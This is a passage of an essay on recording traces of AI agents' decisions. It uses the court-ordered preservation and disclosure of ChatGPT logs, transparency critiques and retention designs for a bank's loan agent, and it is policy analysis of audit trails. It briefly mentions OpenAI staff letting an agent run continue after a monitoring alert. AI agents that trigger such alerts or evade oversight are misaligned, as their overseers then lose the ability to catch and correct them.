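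On 13 May, Wang's *Order* (2025) directed OpenAI to preserve and segregate all output data it would otherwise delete, even where a user or a privacy law called for deletion. OpenAI had not yet said whether it would do this voluntarily. MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025) explains that Wang wanted to know whether deleted chats contained a disproportionate share of the evidence. This concern was reasonable, because someone who uses ChatGPT to get round a newspaper's paywall may well delete the chat afterwards.

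OpenAI normally erases deleted chats within 30 days, according to its *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025). The order suspended this for people with free and ordinary paid accounts, and for most companies that build products on OpenAI's models. It did not affect large organisations with Enterprise accounts, or business customers whose contracts stop OpenAI from storing their data. OpenAI kept the preserved chats in a separate system that only a small legal and security team could open.

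OpenAI objected that the news organisations were seeking an advantage in a commercial dispute by forcing it to disregard its users' decisions. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Balks at Order to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* reports that Wang declined to reconsider and District Judge Sidney Stein declined to overrule her. A few users tried to intervene, but the court refused because they were not parties to the case.

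In October 2025 the two sides agreed to end the general duty from 26 September. OpenAI kept most of what it had already saved, but not conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. It also continued to preserve the output of certain accounts. The GDPR's exception for legal duties covers duties under EU or national law, so an American court order does not automatically qualify. This may help explain why the agreement treated European data differently.

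### Twenty million conversations, then 88 million more

The later dispute was about older conversations, from December 2022 to November 2024. The news organisations asked for 120 million of them and accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million. OpenAI then proposed to hand over only those that matched a search for relevant text, but the news organisations wanted all 20 million.

In a letter to the court, OpenAI (2025) pointed out that its process for removing names and other identifiers would leave in medical details, financial information and confidential source code. It also cited the news organisations' own expert, who had estimated that 0.001 to 0.006 per cent of conversations were relevant, or 200 to 1,200 out of 20 million. The news organisations now claimed 14 to 24 per cent, based on a study that had classed that share of chats as "Seeking Information". OpenAI replied that this class would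 also include a question about how to poach an egg.

OpenAI was right about the eggs, and each useful conversation clearly came with a very large loss of privacy. But a search finds only what people design it to find. The news organisations also wanted to study how often ChatGPT invented statements and attributed them to their papers, and a search for copied sentences would miss many of those inventions.

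Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the full sample on 7 November 2025 and in December refused to reconsider. *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (Bloomberg Law, 2025) reports that she thought OpenAI had not shown how users' privacy was at risk, given the removal of identifiers and a court order restricting use of the data. Stein upheld her decision on 5 January 2026, finding that she had "adequately balanced" privacy against relevance (MLex, *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets*, 2026). In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over 88 million more conversations that had recently come to light (Whitford and Rubenfeld, *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases*, 2026).

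The redactions show how hard it is to protect people while keeping the evidence. According to a motion by the News Plaintiffs (2026), an AI tool made more than 19 billion redactions, or about 950 per conversation, in the version OpenAI delivered in December 2025. Wang called the data "unusable", and OpenAI supplied a less redacted version in January. The motion also accuses OpenAI of concealing that it could search its logs and of deleting conversations after the May order, so that it had to replace more than a million in the sample. *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL* (Moreno, 2026) reports that OpenAI denies violating the order or misrepresenting its abilities. The copyright case was still awaiting summary judgment in early November 2026, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026).

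Opponents of compulsory retention have good reason to cite this dispute. A court order with no end date overrode the deletion choices of a very large number of people who had nothing to do with the lawsuit, and those without a special contract had the least protection.

However, the 20 million conversations came from logs that OpenAI had kept under its own default policy. When the general duty ended, OpenAI said it would not turn over the deleted chats it had preserved from April to September 2025 "at this time". The disclosures are therefore better evidence against keeping so many conversations than against making companies keep them. A logging law could also avoid some of the order's faults by setting a time limit and listing what to keep, but it could not stop a court from extending the limit once somebody had sued.

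### Seeing without knowing

Even a record that harmed nobody's privacy might not make anyone answer for a bad decision. Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford's *Seeing without Knowing* (2018) criticises the idea that seeing inside an algorithm is enough to govern it. It lists ten limits of transparency, several of which apply directly to traces.

Exposure changes little if nobody has the power to act on it. Clara could receive her whole transcript, find the outdated policy and still have no way to make the bank reconsider. An organisation can also hide an important page by releasing so much material that readers never reach it. Openness can shift work onto individuals, who must find, read and interpret the material themselves. Even people who can see a system's parts may not understand how they behave together, especially if the system has changed since. Ananny and Crawford want investigators to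 examine the people, institutions and software together, instead of only the code.

Cruise's San Francisco crash fits this argument well. California and the federal authorities punished the company using legal powers that could not have come from the video.

The argument shows that a record is not enough, but it doesn't show that investigators can do without one. Even a regulator with full powers would need to know which lending policy Clara's agent had opened. More worryingly, managers may feel safe once everything is on file and let the log replace other safeguards.

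*A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems Based on Audit Trails from Access Logs* (Røstad and Edsberg, 2006) gives some support to that worry. It examined a hospital system in which staff could open a patient's record outside their normal permissions if they gave a reason. The log was supposed to deter misuse. Staff used the exception so often that the log grew too large to check for misuse, and the reasons they gave were of little use. This is one old system, and language models can now read logs much more cheaply than people can. But reading a log does not ensure that anyone acts on it. In June 2026, OpenAI's staff looked at an alert about their agents and let the run continue.

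### Short-lived records

Supporters of recording have several replies to the privacy objections, the simplest of which is a rolling buffer. Like a flight recorder, it overwrites old data unless an incident occurs. This works well for crashes because the software can detect them and save the last few minutes automatically.

It works less well for a refusal that looks correct. Suppose a bank receives 1,000 applications a day and applicants eventually challenge 100 of its wrong refusals, 15 of them within 30 days, 60 within six months and 95 within two years.

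| How long the bank keeps each trace | Traces it holds at any time | Challenges that arrive in time |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 30,000 | 15 of 100 |
| 6 months | about 183,000 | 60 of 100 |
| 2 years | 730,000 | 95 of 100 |

The bank could improve on the first row by telling applicants in the refusal letter that they can have their trace frozen, and by keeping a random 1 per cent of traces for two years. The total would rise only to about 37,000, and engineers would have enough old cases to notice that the classifier mislabels people paid by umbrella companies. But an applicant who complained after nine months would nearly always be too late, so a short buffer suits decisions that are easy to redo.

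### Locked records

Encryption lets the bank keep records for longer without reading them. The recorder encrypts each trace with a public key, and only the holder of the matching private key, such as a notary, can open it. A thief who copied the log would get nothing readable, and curious staff could not look up a neighbour's salary. To avoid relying on one notary, the bank can have the private key split into three parts, any two of which can open a trace.

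This protects the log better than it protects the applicant, because the bank's software handled her documents in readable form and the bank could have made another copy. Engineers could also no longer routinely use traces to find faults, and if the notary lost the key, all the evidence would be gone.

Encryption can also make it possible to erase an entry without breaking the hash chain. If each trace has its own key and the software computes the hashes from the encrypted text, deleting the key to Clara's trace makes it unreadable while every hash still matches. Whether this satisfies the right to erasure depends on whether anyone could still recover the data, so every backup of the key must be deleted too. A trace may also contain details about other people, such as Clara's employer, who may want it kept. Most importantly, a bank that can delete a key can destroy evidence as easily as by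 deleting the file. The notary should therefore control deletions and log each one. A court could still forbid the notary to delete anything, as Wang's order stopped OpenAI from deleting chats.

Some would open the records only to an investigator or someone with a warrant. This is a strong safeguard when an inquiry concerns one named person or one accident, but a weaker one when it concerns how often something happens, because the answer may require thousands of files. In the ChatGPT dispute, a judge weighed privacy carefully and still ordered the release of millions. Clara must also be able to see her own data without a warrant, because the GDPR entitles her to request it. Sealed records give no early warning unless software checks each trace before it is sealed.

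### Recording in proportion to the harm

The remaining reply is to record less where less can go wrong, keeping hardly any record of a film recommendation but a good one of a mortgage refusal. But operators have to judge the possible harm in advance, and people ask the same chatbot about eggs and about chest pain. A scale based on a system's purpose might have rated OpenAI's agents as low-risk in July 2026, because they were only taking a test. What a system can do is a better guide than its purpose. An agent that can send money or reach the internet needs a fuller record than one that can only draft a letter for a clerk.

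Operators can also choose fields that reveal faults but little about people. The bank could find the error in Boris's case from a few entries, mainly the 14 months left on his contract and the note that the software had not tested the exception. Anna's case is harder, because checking her label requires her payslips. But the bank already has those in her loan file, so the trace needs only a reference to them and a salted hash, provided the bank keeps the loan file at least as long as the trace.
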